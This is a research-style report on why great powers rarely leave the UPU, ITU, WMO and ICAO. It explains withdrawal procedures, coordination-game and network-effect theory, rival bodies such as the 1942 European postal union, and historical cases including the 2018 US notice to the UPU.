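# Why great powers rarely leave technical coordination bodies such as the UPU and ITU

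## What the postal, telecommunication, weather and aviation bodies do, and what counts as leaving one

Technical coordination bodies are intergovernmental organisations that mainly set common rules so that separately run national networks can work together. Two of the oldest are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which governments founded in 1865 to link their telegraph lines, and the Universal Postal Union (UPU), which followed in 1874. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) took their present form after the Second World War. All four are specialised agencies of the United Nations, and nearly every state belongs to them.

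Great powers have often quarrelled inside these bodies but have almost never left them. "Great powers" here means the United States, the Soviet Union and then Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan, each in the periods when it was a leading state. Some of them have been readier to leave other kinds of organisation. Japan and Germany left the League of Nations, and the United States has twice left UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. A common explanation is that mail, radio, weather data and air traffic all run on networks, and a state that left would lose its connections to the remaining members.

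### The four bodies

Because of the UPU, a person can buy a stamp in one country and have another country's postal service deliver the letter. Under the UPU's *1874 Constitution of the Universal Postal Union* (2026), the member countries form a "single postal territory". Each must exchange letters with the others. Each must also carry mail bound for a third country and treat it like its own, a duty known as freedom of transit. This duty allows a letter from Bolivia to Laos to cross several other countries on the way. Each of the UPU's more than 190 member countries designates a public or private operator to carry the mail. The detailed rules for letters and parcels are in a separate agreement, the Universal Postal Convention, which binds every member, according to the UPU's *Overview of the Acts of the Union*.

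Radio signals cross borders, and two stations on the same frequency can drown each other out. Under its constitution, the ITU allocates bands of the radio spectrum and registers the frequencies that governments assign to their stations. It also registers positions in geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. This is meant to avoid "harmful interference", which endangers safety services, or seriously degrades or repeatedly interrupts a radio service working within the rules. Once a government has registered a television satellite's frequency and orbital position, other countries can plan around them when they launch their own satellites. The ITU also sets technical standards for telecommunications. More than 190 states belong to it, and companies can join its technical sectors.

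Weather forecasting needs measurements from far beyond the country being forecast. A five-day forecast for Paris starts from readings taken over the Atlantic and North America. The convention of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), printed in its *Basic Documents No. 1* (2013), commits the organisation to promoting networks of observing stations, the rapid exchange of their data and common methods of measurement, so that pressure readings from different countries can be compared. The organisation grew out of a congress of meteorologists in Vienna in 1873, and its convention came into force in 1950. In December 2023 it had 193 member states and territories, according to WMO's *About us* page. A territory can join if it runs its own weather service.

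Governments signed ICAO's founding treaty, the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), in Chicago in 1944. A state that joins the convention becomes a member of ICAO, and ICAO's list of the parties, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, has 193 entries. The parties agree to provide air navigation facilities and to follow common procedures, codes and markings. An aircraft on an international flight carries a certificate of airworthiness and crew licences issued or accepted by the country where it is registered. On a flight from Nairobi to Mumbai, for example, pilots and controllers follow the same procedures, and the Indian authorities don't need to re-examine the crew on landing.

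### How a state leaves

Leaving any of the four takes one letter and about a year. The state needs nobody's permission.

| Body | Clause | Who receives the notice | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPU | Constitution, Article 13 (formerly Article 12) | Director-General of the UPU's secretariat | One year from receipt |
| ITU | Constitution, Article 57 | Secretary-General | One year from receipt |
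| WMO | Convention, Article 30 | Secretary-General | Twelve months |
| ICAO | Chicago Convention, Article 95 | United States government, which keeps the treaty's records | One year from receipt |

A state leaves by sending a notice of withdrawal, though the treaties mostly use the older word "denunciation". The UPU's withdrawal clause was Article 12 when the United States cited it in its 2018 notice, and it is now Article 13. The UPU's secretariat renumbers the articles when it publishes consolidated texts, as a note in the UPU's *Third Additional Protocol to the General Regulations of the Universal Postal Union* explains. The 1964 text, which the United Nations published in its treaty series, already included the one-year wait, but it had a departing state write to the Swiss government, which passed the notice on. That route has since changed.

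In practice, a state can cancel its notice of withdrawal before the year is up, although none of the four clauses covers this. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules, allows it. Guatemala gave ICAO notice on 13 June 1952 and cancelled it on 8 December, according to the treaty notes of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). The United States cancelled its notice to the UPU in 2019.

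Rejoining after a completed withdrawal is also easy, at least on paper. Any member of the United Nations can join the UPU or the ITU by formally accepting the treaties, without a vote of the existing members. The WMO adds only the condition that the country have a weather service. Since a government could leave within about a year and later rejoin this way, legal obstacles cannot explain why great powers rarely leave.

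### What does not count as leaving

On the political science website Good Authority, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas define withdrawal as a member's legal termination of its own membership. They treat exit as a process that can start with threats and move through a formal announcement and a waiting period, but withdrawal is complete only when membership ends. The United States completed its withdrawal from UNESCO in 2018.

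A threat to leave comes before formal notice and has no legal effect. President Trump threatened in 2018 to take the United States out of NATO, the Western military alliance, but never gave notice. Notice has legal effect, but the state remains a member until the notice period ends. The United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO again, but it remains a member until 31 December 2026. If a state withdraws its notice in time, as the United States did at the UPU, its membership continues unbroken. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) point out in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* that news reports about "withdrawals" often concern threats or announcements, which makes departures look more common than they are.

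The other members suspend a state by taking away some or all of its rights, usually until it meets a condition. African regional organisations suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups. The three governments later chose to withdraw from the West African bloc ECOWAS over the same dispute. The WMO convention allows its congress to suspend a member that fails to pay or otherwise breaks its obligations.

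A state that doesn't pay its dues can lose its vote and still remain a member. An ITU member loses its vote while it owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two years. UNESCO has a similar rule, under which the United States lost its vote in 2013 after it stopped paying in 2011. It remained a member until the end of 2018.

A state that joins late has not left either, though a map of members in a given year would show the same gap. Japan became a party to the Chicago Convention only in October 1953, according to WIPO's notes, so its earlier absence was not an exit. The years a country spent outside are still worth studying for what it lost by not being a member.

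In the last group of cases, states stay in an organisation but decline some of its rules, for example by refusing a particular treaty. A revision of the ITU's binding regulations takes effect only for states that have consented to it, although a state that signs it and then says nothing for 36 months counts as having consented. The United States declined to sign a revision of the telecommunication regulations in 2012 and remained an ITU member.

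A state can also remain a member but make a reservation, a formal statement that it does not accept part of a treaty or decision. The UPU allows no reservations to its constitution. A reservation to its postal rules needs a justification, must fit the purposes of the union, and must win the same majority as the rules it modifies. ITU members can attach reservations when they sign revised regulations. The WMO has a looser procedure, in which a member that finds a technical requirement impracticable tells the Secretary-General why and whether the difficulty is temporary or final.

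There are also standing exemptions. One that matters particularly to great powers lets ITU members keep "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", though they must prevent harmful interference so far as possible. All this flexibility suggests that states might also stay for a reason that has little to do with networks, namely that membership requires too little of them to be worth ending.

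### The claim and the evidence that can test it

This report tests the claim that no great power has ever completed a withdrawal from the UPU, the ITU, the WMO or ICAO. The one formal exception is the Republic of China, which gave notice under the Chicago Convention on 31 May 1950, ceased to be a party a year later and ratified the treaty again in December 1953, according to WIPO. By then its government had retreated to Taiwan, though it still held China's seat at the United Nations. Whether this counts as a great power leaving is debatable, so "almost none" is safer than "none".

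The proposed explanation is that leaving would cut a state off from a network. For this to be right, the network must be worth a lot to the state, a non-member must lose much of that value, the state must be unable to replace it through an outside option such as bilateral agreements or a rival body, and governments must stay for this reason and not some other.

The treaties give reason for caution about the second of these. Nothing in them requires members to shut out a state that has left. Each ITU member is free to set its own terms for exchanging traffic with non-members. UPU members whose postal operators serve territories outside the union must act as go-betweens for the other members, so mail can reach at least some places beyond the membership. A departing state certainly loses its entitlements. Other countries would no longer owe it delivery or transit under the union's rules, and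 it would have to negotiate replacements with as many of them as it needed. How much a state is harmed by leaving therefore depends on how hard those replacements are to get, which may differ a good deal between mail delivery and satellite frequencies.

The answer also matters for proposals to create an international AI agency, an intergovernmental organisation that would set, certify or verify rules for advanced AI. If great powers stay in the postal and radio bodies because of network benefits, they might stay in an AI agency for the same reason, provided it offered something a state could not get without being a member.

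States seldom leave international organisations of any kind, so a count of exits is weak evidence on its own. Comparing these four bodies with ones that run no network is more useful. If great powers leave both kinds just as rarely, the network explanation is much weaker, and statistical studies covering hundreds of organisations can be used to look for a difference. Where a government came close to leaving, case studies of its statements and preparations may show whether officials feared losing a service and what substitutes they had arranged. The experience of states outside a body is evidence of how much a non-member can arrange for itself, although most of those cases are old because membership is now nearly universal. Before any of this, theory is needed to separate the several kinds of benefit that "network" covers, since a state that leaves does not lose them all.

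## Theory: how network effects and coordination make leaving costly

Political scientists often describe the problem that a body like the ITU solves as a coordination game, in which each state wants to use the same rule as the others, though they may disagree about which rule is best. Suppose two states, A and B, must each choose a technical rule, X or Y, for a service that crosses their border. A has built its equipment around X and B around Y. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

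| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If A and B choose different rules, the service fails and both get nothing. If both choose X, the service works, and A does somewhat better because only B has to rebuild.

### Why members stay and still quarrel

Suppose X has become the common rule. B gets 2 and would prefer 3, but it would get 0 if it switched to Y alone. A has no reason to switch either, and the same would be true if both states had settled on Y. Arthur Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, called such arrangements self-enforcing. A state that departs from the rule hurts itself at once, so nobody needs to police the rule.

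The states can still fight over which rule to use. B gains nothing by switching secretly, since a mismatch helps it only if A notices and gives way. Stein therefore treated defection from a coordination rule as a public bargaining move, in which a state accepts a loss to force the others onto a different rule. In the example, B loses the 2 it would have earned for each year it holds out. If A gives way after one year, B then earns 1 more a year and recovers its loss in two years. A government that expects the rule to last for decades may well find this worthwhile. James Fearon (1998) argued more generally, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, that an agreement is easier to enforce when states expect it to last, but that they then also have more reason to bargain hard over its terms.

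A common body helps because, without an agreed rule, states have to guess what others will choose. Suppose A and B must choose at the same time without consulting. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each picks its own favourite with a probability of three in five. They end up with different rules 52 percent of the time, and each gets 1.2 on average, whereas under an agreed rule even the less favoured state gets 2.

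Someone still has to pick the rule. Stein compared the choice to two cars meeting at a crossroads. The drivers could agree that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens, so the Volkswagen driver always waits, or that the car on the right goes first, so each driver sometimes waits. He called the Cadillac rule "coordination for the powerful".

Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) argues that power has mostly decided such questions in international communications. The outcomes (3, 2) and (2, 3) both lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In Krasner's account, states had little trouble reaching the frontier but disagreed about which point on it to choose. There was little conflict over the radio spectrum before the 1970s or over telecommunications before the 1980s, when states mainly wanted to avoid results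 bad for all of them. Conflict grew after new technologies changed who was powerful and what each state wanted. Even so, Krasner held that every party would have been worse off without common arrangements.

He also described two areas, radio broadcasting and satellite observation of the Earth, where no common rules emerged. States disagreed on basic principles, power was very unequal, and the stronger states did as they pleased. A satellite's owner can photograph a country without that country's help, so the owner has much less need to agree on a rule.

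### When a threat to leave is credible

Suppose again that X is the common rule, but B can now leave the organisation as well as choose between X and Y. Its decision then also depends on its outside option, the best it can get without the organisation.

- If B's outside option is worth less than 2, B would lose by leaving, even though it dislikes the rule. Its threat is a bluff. This is lock-in.
- If the outside option is worth between 2 and 3, B would rather leave than live with X, but would rather stay under Y than leave. The threat is credible, and A has a good reason to give way, since it gets 2 under Y and possibly nothing if B goes.
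- If the outside option is worth more than 3, B leaves whichever rule A offers.

A already has the rule it wants, so leaving makes sense only if the outside option is worth more than 3. Great powers helped write many of the technical bodies' rules, so they have often been in A's position. That alone could partly explain why they rarely leave.

In practice, A cannot observe B's outside option, and B has reason to exaggerate it. Draft agreements with other countries, or trials of a substitute service, are better evidence than speeches because they cost money and would be useless if B intended to stay. A formal notice of withdrawal is stronger evidence than a speech but weaker than these preparations. The government can still cancel it, so both sides have about a year to bargain, as the United States and the other UPU members did over postal rates in 2018–2019.

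### The prisoner's dilemma is a different problem

Some international agreements exist to stop states from doing something each would like to do. Suppose two states agree to limit a weapon. Each is safer if both keep the limit, but would be even better off if it were the only one to break it.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaks the limit** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

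A gets one more by breaking the limit, whatever B does. If B keeps the limit, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B breaks it, A gets 1 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both break the limit and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and limits on AI development may have the same structure.

A state that leaves such an agreement gains at first, as its payoff rises from 3 to 4 for as long as the other side keeps the limit. In the coordination game, a state that abandons the common rule drops from 2 to 0 immediately. States therefore keep to a limit only because they fear retaliation. If B responds by breaking the limit for good, A has gained 1 for one year and loses 2 in every year after it. Breaking the limit does not benefit A overall if it values each year at least a third as much as the year before. A government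 that expects a war soon may value the future less than that. Stein doubted that concern for the future is usually enough to hold states to an agreement, because states can disappear and the first betrayal may be disastrous for the victim. Arms control agreements therefore need precise definitions of cheating and ways to detect it. He noted that coffee exporters, who had agreed to share out a market, needed similar policing.

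Duncan Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued against scholars' tendency to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the model for all cooperation, because some problems of cooperation have very different properties. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with 190 members, each has many others to exploit and a fair chance that nobody will notice, whereas a state that uses its own rule in a coordination game of the same size loses contact with 189 others.

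Members of a technical body can sometimes gain by breaking its rules. Coordination over radio frequencies works as long as every state regards interference as the worst result. Stein observed that as more countries wanted frequencies, some came to see having no frequency as worse. They preferred to broadcast over another station's signal in the hope that the other station would give up. The rule was no longer self-enforcing for those countries, and they called for planned allocation instead.

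### What size does to the cost of leaving

A game between two equal states leaves out size, which distinguishes a great power, but a simple network example includes it. A network effect is the rise in a network's value to each member as others join. The example measures that value by the traffic a state can exchange.

Suppose one large state has 30 percent of world traffic and 70 small states have 1 percent each. Suppose also that traffic between any two states is proportional to the product of their shares. The large state then exchanges 30 units (30 × 1) with each small state, for a total of 2,100. Each small state exchanges 30 units with the large state and 1 with each of the other 69 small states, for a total of 99.

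| What happens | Loss to the large state | Loss to small states |
|---|---|---|
| The large state leaves and has no substitute | All 2,100 units (100%) | 30 of 99 units each (about 30%) |
| The large state leaves but signs deals with 56 of the 70 | 420 of 2,100 units (20%) | Nothing for the 56; about 30% for each of the other 14 |
| One small state leaves and has no substitute | 30 of 2,100 units (about 1.4%) | All 99 units for the leaver; about 1% for each of the others |

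If a large state leaves and has no substitute for the body, it loses all its foreign links, while each small member loses less than a third of its own. This is the simplest form of the network explanation, and it seems to make leaving irrational for any state. But it overstates the harm to large countries because they tend to have a lot of domestic traffic, which leaving doesn't affect. Even if they lost every foreign link, most of their letters and calls might continue as before.

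The more serious problem is the assumption that the large state has no substitute for membership. Suppose it signs bilateral deals with partners that carry 80 percent of its foreign traffic. It then loses only the other 20 percent, and the partners that signed lose nothing. The small states without a deal still lose about 30 percent of their traffic, a larger share than the state that left loses.

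If the large state negotiates such a deal with one small state and the talks fail, the small state loses about 30 percent of its foreign traffic and the large state about 1.4 percent. The small state also has to worry that its neighbours will sign first. If all 70 small states refused together, the large state would lose all its foreign traffic, but the UPU and ITU treaties don't require members to refuse, and each small state is better off signing.

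Combining these figures with the payoffs of the coordination game shows when the large state's threat to leave is credible. Suppose the state gets 2 under the current rule and would get 3 under the rule it prefers. If it leaves and its partners accept its preferred rule for 80 percent of its traffic, it gets 80 percent of 3, or 2.4, which is more than 2, so the threat is credible. It breaks even at about two-thirds of its traffic. If the partners insist on the old rule, it gets 80 percent of 2, or 1.6, and should stay. A large state therefore needs good terms as well as willing partners, and the lopsided negotiation just described might get it those terms.

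Network effects that lock a small state in can thus give a large one bargaining power. If other members see that a great power could leave and keep most of its traffic, they may prefer to change the rule it objects to. The great power then stays, and the membership record shows no exit, even though the other members had good reason to think it would leave.

Whether bilateral deals are realistic depends on how many a departing state needs. A single state leaving the UPU would need at most 191, and a large state whose traffic is concentrated on a few partners could cover most of it with perhaps a dozen. If the union vanished, the world's 192 postal operators would need 18,336 deals, one for each pair. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Four possible outcomes of America's withdrawal from the Universal Postal Union* noted that the UPU's payment system spares operators a separate treaty for each pair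 of countries. Marchand's essay in the *Virginia Journal of International Law* describes the "haphazard" postal arrangements before 1874 as costly enough that leading powers, including the United States and Germany, wanted a common framework.

### Rival bodies and states that can go it alone

A state that leaves can also join or found another organisation. *Can the Liberal Order be Sustained?* (2020), by the legal scholar Bryan Druzin, compares international organisations to languages and social media platforms. People find it hard to give up English or Facebook because everybody they want to reach uses it, and Druzin argues that organisations such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization hold their members in a similar way. He proposes "treaty hacking", in which governments design treaties to strengthen these network effects.

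In *How to Destroy the Liberal International Order*, Druzin (2024) later considered how lock-in might fail. An organisation without competitors can look strong even if its members stay only because they have nowhere else to go. He called such a system a "brittle order". He warned that if other countries tried to contain China, China and its partners would build parallel institutions, and dissatisfied members could then leave the old ones quickly.

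The payoffs above show how this might happen. Suppose a rival body adopts rule Y, the old body keeps rule X, and the two networks don't connect. A state that prefers Y gets a payoff of 3 times the rival's share of world traffic if it moves, and 2 times the old body's share if it stays. It gains by moving once the rival has more than 40 percent. A state that prefers X gains by moving only when the rival has more than 60 percent. With the rival at 35 percent, no member wants to leave the old body, and it looks secure. At 45 percent, every member that prefers Y wants to leave, and if there are enough of them, they carry the rival past 60 percent and the rest follow. If engineers connect the two networks, however, the lock-in disappears because a state can change bodies without losing any links.

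It isn't clear that Druzin's comparison suits all the organisations he applied it to. English is more useful when more people speak it, but it is harder to say what a member of the United Nations loses when another state leaves. Stein thought that UN membership alone did not constrain states' decisions at all. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes American withdrawals from UN bodies and from climate and human rights agreements, and predicts a world of overlapping regional orders with weaker universal institutions. Most of the bodies and agreements it lists don't run networks. If members could leave them without a rival to join, lock-in was probably weak from the start.

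In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy centred his theory on the availability of alternatives, arguing that policy areas, like markets, differ in how much competition they allow. Development aid can come from one government, a group of governments or a private foundation, so a dissatisfied member of an aid organisation can take its money elsewhere. Lending in a financial crisis is harder to replicate. In a Stanford News interview, *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, Lipscy said that a rival to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) would need a great deal of money, access to sensitive information and the political cover that a broad membership provides. The IMF's members are therefore locked in, even those that consider it unfair.

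Lipscy tested this on the IMF and the World Bank, which share an origin and have similar structures but work in different policy areas. The comparison is also the subject of his article *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015). In the early 1980s Japan began to press both organisations for more votes, more Japanese staff and more recognition of its views on development, and threatened to withhold contributions. It got what it wanted much sooner at the World Bank, where aid donors have alternatives. These are only two cases, but the organisations are similar enough to make the comparison fairly good.

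The theory makes a count of exits hard to interpret. Members with good alternatives will leave an organisation that does not satisfy them. An organisation may therefore have few exits because it satisfies its members or because they have nowhere else to go. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what members asked for and whether they got it.

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) showed how a state can end up in an organisation that makes it worse off than it was before the organisation existed. Suppose state B has an arrangement with state A that is worth 2.5 to B. A and several other states then replace the old arrangement with a new body. B now gets 2 if it joins and close to nothing if it doesn't, so it joins, though it would prefer the old arrangement. Gruber called A's ability to proceed without B, and so remove the option B liked best, "go-it-alone power". One of his cases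 was Mexico's decision to seek a North American trade agreement after the United States and Canada had already made one.

Continued membership therefore doesn't prove that a state is glad the organisation exists. Great powers are more likely to be in A's position. A great power that can gather enough partners to found a body may also be able to gather enough to replace one, so its threat to leave is more serious than a small state's.

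### INTELSAT: the members stayed and the service moved

One of Lipscy's cases, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (INTELSAT), did work similar to that of the technical bodies. A treaty set it up to run a satellite system that would connect every country. The United States led the 1960s talks that produced it, according to the 1997 *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason* of the US telecommunications agency NTIA. Kenneth Katkin, in *Communication Breakdown?*, counts 85 founding members in 1971.

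For years INTELSAT had hardly any competition. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, a law review article, recorded that the United States sent all its commercial satellite traffic between continents over the INTELSAT system. But five companies were by then seeking US government permission to run their own satellite services to Europe or Latin America. In August 1985 Congress declared, in a provision reprinted in the *U.S. Code* (2004), that American policy was to support INTELSAT's global system and to give consumers a variety of services. By the late 1980s, as Katkin describes, INTELSAT faced substantial private competition, and by 2000 private satellites and undersea fibre optic cables had spread widely. Gleason testified that the United States was pressing for a restructuring to favour competition.

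INTELSAT's members turned its satellite business into a private company in 2001 but kept a small treaty organisation, now called ITSO, to make sure the company continued to connect all countries. Before ITSO's original charter ran out in 2013, SpaceNews reported that the organisation had roughly 150 member states and five full-time employees. ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) described the market as a "very competitive satellite environment".

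This is broadly what Lipscy's theory predicts. Once members had alternatives, the organisation had to change. Some of those alternatives came from American companies that needed their own government's permission, so a great power can help create its outside option as well as find it. The United States did not have to withdraw to get a different system. Much of the traffic that once depended on INTELSAT can now travel by other routes, so a list of ITSO's members would make leaving look harder than it is.

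### Can an outsider simply copy the standard?

One objection to the whole network explanation is that the benefit of a common rule may come from the rule itself rather than from membership in the body that wrote it. Stein himself held that conventions are enough to solve coordination problems without institutions. He gives the example of Western European railways, which could run trains across borders because they had adopted the same gauge. He also cites the ICAO rule that a flight control centre must always have enough English speakers on duty to talk to foreign pilots, and pilots from countries outside ICAO can learn English too.

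In the coordination game, a state that leaves and keeps using rule X still gets a payoff of about 2. It saves its dues but loses its vote on the next version of the rule. The state loses little by leaving, but it has almost no reason to leave because it is still using the rule it disliked. Great powers might stay in technical bodies for this reason rather than because they are locked in, and a count of exits can't distinguish between the two explanations.

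The objection is strong for published standards but weaker for services that other states must provide. A country can print its address labels in the approved format, but a foreign postal service still has to deliver the letter. Likewise, an empty radio frequency is a safe choice only if other countries stay off it. Such benefits may be club goods, which members can share without much reducing what each receives and can withhold from non-members.

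Members may not want to deny non-members the benefits of coordination. If a former member stopped coordinating its transmitters, its neighbours would also suffer interference, so they would have good reason to keep working with it. Cutting a country out of an exchange of weather data would also deprive the remaining members of that country's observations. Members lose more by excluding a large state when more of the body's work protects them from one another.

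### Four conditions and what they predict

Network effects make leaving costly to a great power when four conditions hold together.

1. **The value of membership grows with the number of members.** Otherwise a state that leaves loses only whatever the organisation itself gave it, such as advice or a grant.
2. **The body controls access.** It, or its members acting together, must be able and willing to withhold the benefit from a state that leaves. A published standard fails this test.
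3. **Bilateral deals are a poor substitute.** This is the hardest condition to meet for a large state, which may need only a few deals and can get good terms. A rival body or a new technology can serve the same purpose.
4. **Members gain little by breaking the rules.** If they gain a lot, the problem is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and leaving is a way to escape a limit.

If the explanation is right, the historical and statistical evidence should show several things.

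- Great powers should leave bodies that run networks less often than bodies that don't.
- Disputes in technical bodies should be mostly open ones about which rule to adopt or how to share its costs. Widespread secret cheating would suggest a prisoner's dilemma.
- A great power that seriously means to leave should first arrange substitutes. One that gives notice without them is either bluffing or expects to lose little.
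- Other members should make larger concessions to a great power with good substitutes than to a small state with the same complaint.
- States outside a body should have trouble getting services that members control, and little trouble using standards that anyone can copy. If outsiders get both easily, the objection about copying is largely correct.
- Exits should become more common after a rival body or a new technology appears, even if members are no angrier than before.

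## The historical record: what great powers left and what they kept

Of the 28 pairings between seven great powers and four bodies, only one includes a completed withdrawal, the Republic of China's exit from ICAO in 1951. The table gives the year each membership began and any later gaps and returns. "By" marks a year in which a state was certainly taking part again.

| State | UPU | ITU | WMO | ICAO |
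|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1875 | 1908 for radio, 1934 in full | 1950 | 1947 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1875 | 1865 | 1950 | 1970 |
| China | 1914; Beijing has held the seat since 1972 | 1920; Beijing since 1972 | Early 1950s; Beijing since 1972 | 1947; left 1951, back 1953; Beijing since 1971 |
| United Kingdom | 1875 | 1871 | 1950 | 1947 |
| France | 1876 | 1865 | 1950 | 1947 |
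| Germany | 1875; outside after 1945; West Germany by 1955 | 1865; outside after 1945; West Germany by 1952 | 1954 | 1956 |
| Japan | 1877; outside after 1945; back by 1952 | 1879; outside after 1945; back by 1952 | 1953 | 1953 |

These memberships add up to roughly 3,000 years, with one exit. Whether that shows strong lock-in depends on how often the same governments left other organizations.

### Gaps in the table that were not withdrawals

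The United States stayed out of the International Telegraph Union, the ITU's predecessor, for more than forty years. The union's European founders ran their own telegraphs, but American telegraphs belonged to private companies, which Washington did not want to bind to the union's rules. Britain stayed out for a similar reason and joined in 1871, after nationalising its inland telegraphs. The United States first joined a separate radio agreement, which took effect in 1908, and became a full member when governments merged the telegraph and radio agreements in the 1930s. The case shows that a large country could exchange telegrams with Europe through company contracts when a handful of cable firms carried the traffic.

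The Soviet Union also refused to join ICAO at first. Moscow turned its delegation back shortly before the Chicago conference opened in 1944, objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, and became a member only in 1970. Earlier, revolutionary Russia had missed the postal congress of 1920 but signed the next convention, in 1924.

The Allies occupied Germany and Japan and controlled their foreign relations, so neither country chose to be outside the UPU and the ITU after 1945. The other members wrote the new postal and telecommunication conventions of 1947 without them. Both countries returned within about ten years.

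Two governments claimed China's seat. The UPU's executive committee admitted a delegate from Beijing in 1950, but the members soon returned the seat to the Republic of China, which by then governed from Taiwan. After the UN General Assembly recognised Beijing in October 1971, the four bodies did the same within months. China remained a member throughout, and the government in Taipei lost a seat it wanted to keep.

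The remaining case is the Republic of China, which gave ICAO notice of its withdrawal in 1950. At about the same time it left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), but it kept its seats in the postal and telecommunication unions. It had just lost the mainland, and with it nearly all the airports and air routes that ICAO's rules covered. This fits the network explanation fairly well, since a government that no longer controls its part of a network gets little from membership, but a shortage of money would explain it just as well.

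### Germany, Japan and the rival union of 1942

When we compare the organisations that one government left and kept at the same time, its leaders, their ideology and their general view of international organisations are the same for both groups. But the organisations differ in many ways besides whether they run a network. Those the government kept may also be cheaper, older or less political, or give it more influence, and any of these could be why it stayed.

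Germany and Japan are the earliest clear examples. Both announced in 1933 that they would leave the League of Nations, and both later left the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions. Neither left the postal or the telecommunication union. Both governments were hostile to international supervision and were preparing for war or already fighting one, but they kept signing postal conventions with League members.

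Germany then had a chance to replace the two unions. In October 1942 German and Italian officials met postal administrators from allied, occupied and dependent countries in Vienna and founded the European Postal and Telecommunications Union. Its thirteen members included Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Finland, Denmark and the Netherlands. They agreed to simplify postage among themselves and to coordinate their telephone and telegraph services. The new union took effect in 1943 and collapsed with Germany's defeat.

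Members could join the new union without leaving the UPU, whose convention already allowed them to form closer unions among themselves. The founders presented theirs as one of these. The UPU's office in neutral Switzerland kept working throughout the war. Germany still needed postal routes to Switzerland, Sweden, Spain and Portugal, and mail for prisoners of war had to cross enemy and neutral territory.

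The episode helps test the idea that a rival body makes exits more likely. Germany dominated most of the European continent and could dictate terms to many of its partners, so its alternative to the UPU was about as good as any state's has ever been. It used that position to add a regional union to the worldwide one. But the episode lasted only two and a half years, and nobody can say what a victorious Germany would have done with the UPU.

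### What the Soviet bloc left after 1949

In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data, withdrawals reached one of their peaks in 1949–1952, when the Soviet Union and its allies left global organisations and built regional ones. They left the WHO, FAO, UNESCO and Interpol, among others.

The Soviet Union itself belonged to only one of those four at the time, the WHO. In February 1949 it announced its departure, together with Ukraine and Byelorussia, two Soviet republics that had their own seats. It complained about the organisation's cost and poor results. Its allies followed over the next year or so, and Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary also left FAO and stopped taking part in UNESCO. The Soviet exit from the WHO was legally doubtful because the WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. The organisation therefore treated the absentees as inactive members, and the Soviet Union resumed its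 place in the later 1950s.

During the same years the Soviet Union remained in the UPU, the ITU and the new WMO. Poland and Czechoslovakia also stayed in ICAO, which they had joined before the communists consolidated power. The Soviet government was dissatisfied with these bodies. It fought over who should represent China, and it rejected the radio frequency plan that most ITU members accepted in 1951.

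| Organisation | Soviet Union, 1949–1952 | What a state outside would lose |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Left | Health programmes, advice and disease reports |
| UPU | Stayed | Other members' duty to deliver and forward its mail |
| ITU | Stayed | Its part in registering frequencies and writing telecommunication rules |
| WMO | Stayed | Its part in organising the exchange of weather data |
| ICAO | Never joined | Its part in writing rules for international flights |

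The Soviet government gave up three seats in the WHO, so the extra votes it had from holding three seats in the postal and telecommunication unions don't easily explain why it stayed in them. Cost is harder to rule out. The WHO ran programmes in the field and had a much larger budget than either union, so the Soviet government saved more by leaving it.

ICAO is a difficult case for the network explanation because it is a network body and the Soviet Union stayed out of it for 23 years. But few foreign airlines flew there, and the government was reluctant to open its airspace. A state gains more from a network the more it wants to use it, and Stalin's government wanted mail, telegrams and weather reports from abroad much more than it wanted foreign aircraft.

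In 1957 the communist states founded their own organisation for posts and telecommunications. As with the union of 1942, its members used it for traffic among themselves and stayed in the UPU and the ITU.

### American exits before 2025

The United States left the ILO in 1977 and returned in 1980. In *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO*, Brett Schaefer (2026) attributes the departure to complaints of bias and politicisation. He argues that President Carter could leave without much loss because the organisation was useful to the United States but not vital. In his view, American workers already had strong legal protections, and Washington didn't need the ILO's help to enforce them.

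The Reagan administration gave UNESCO notice of withdrawal in December 1983, and the United States left a year later. It rejoined in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas link the 2003 return to budget cuts and hiring changes at UNESCO, and to the Bush administration's search for support over Iraq. The first Trump administration gave the WHO notice of withdrawal in 2020, and President Biden cancelled it in January 2021.

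Through all this the United States remained in the four technical bodies. It came closest to leaving one in 2018, when it gave notice to the UPU. The same administration gave notice to UNESCO and the UPU within about a year, then completed the UNESCO exit but cancelled the UPU withdrawal after a deal on postal rates. The UPU's role in running a network did not prevent the notice, but it may have given the other members a stronger reason to make concessions to keep the United States in.

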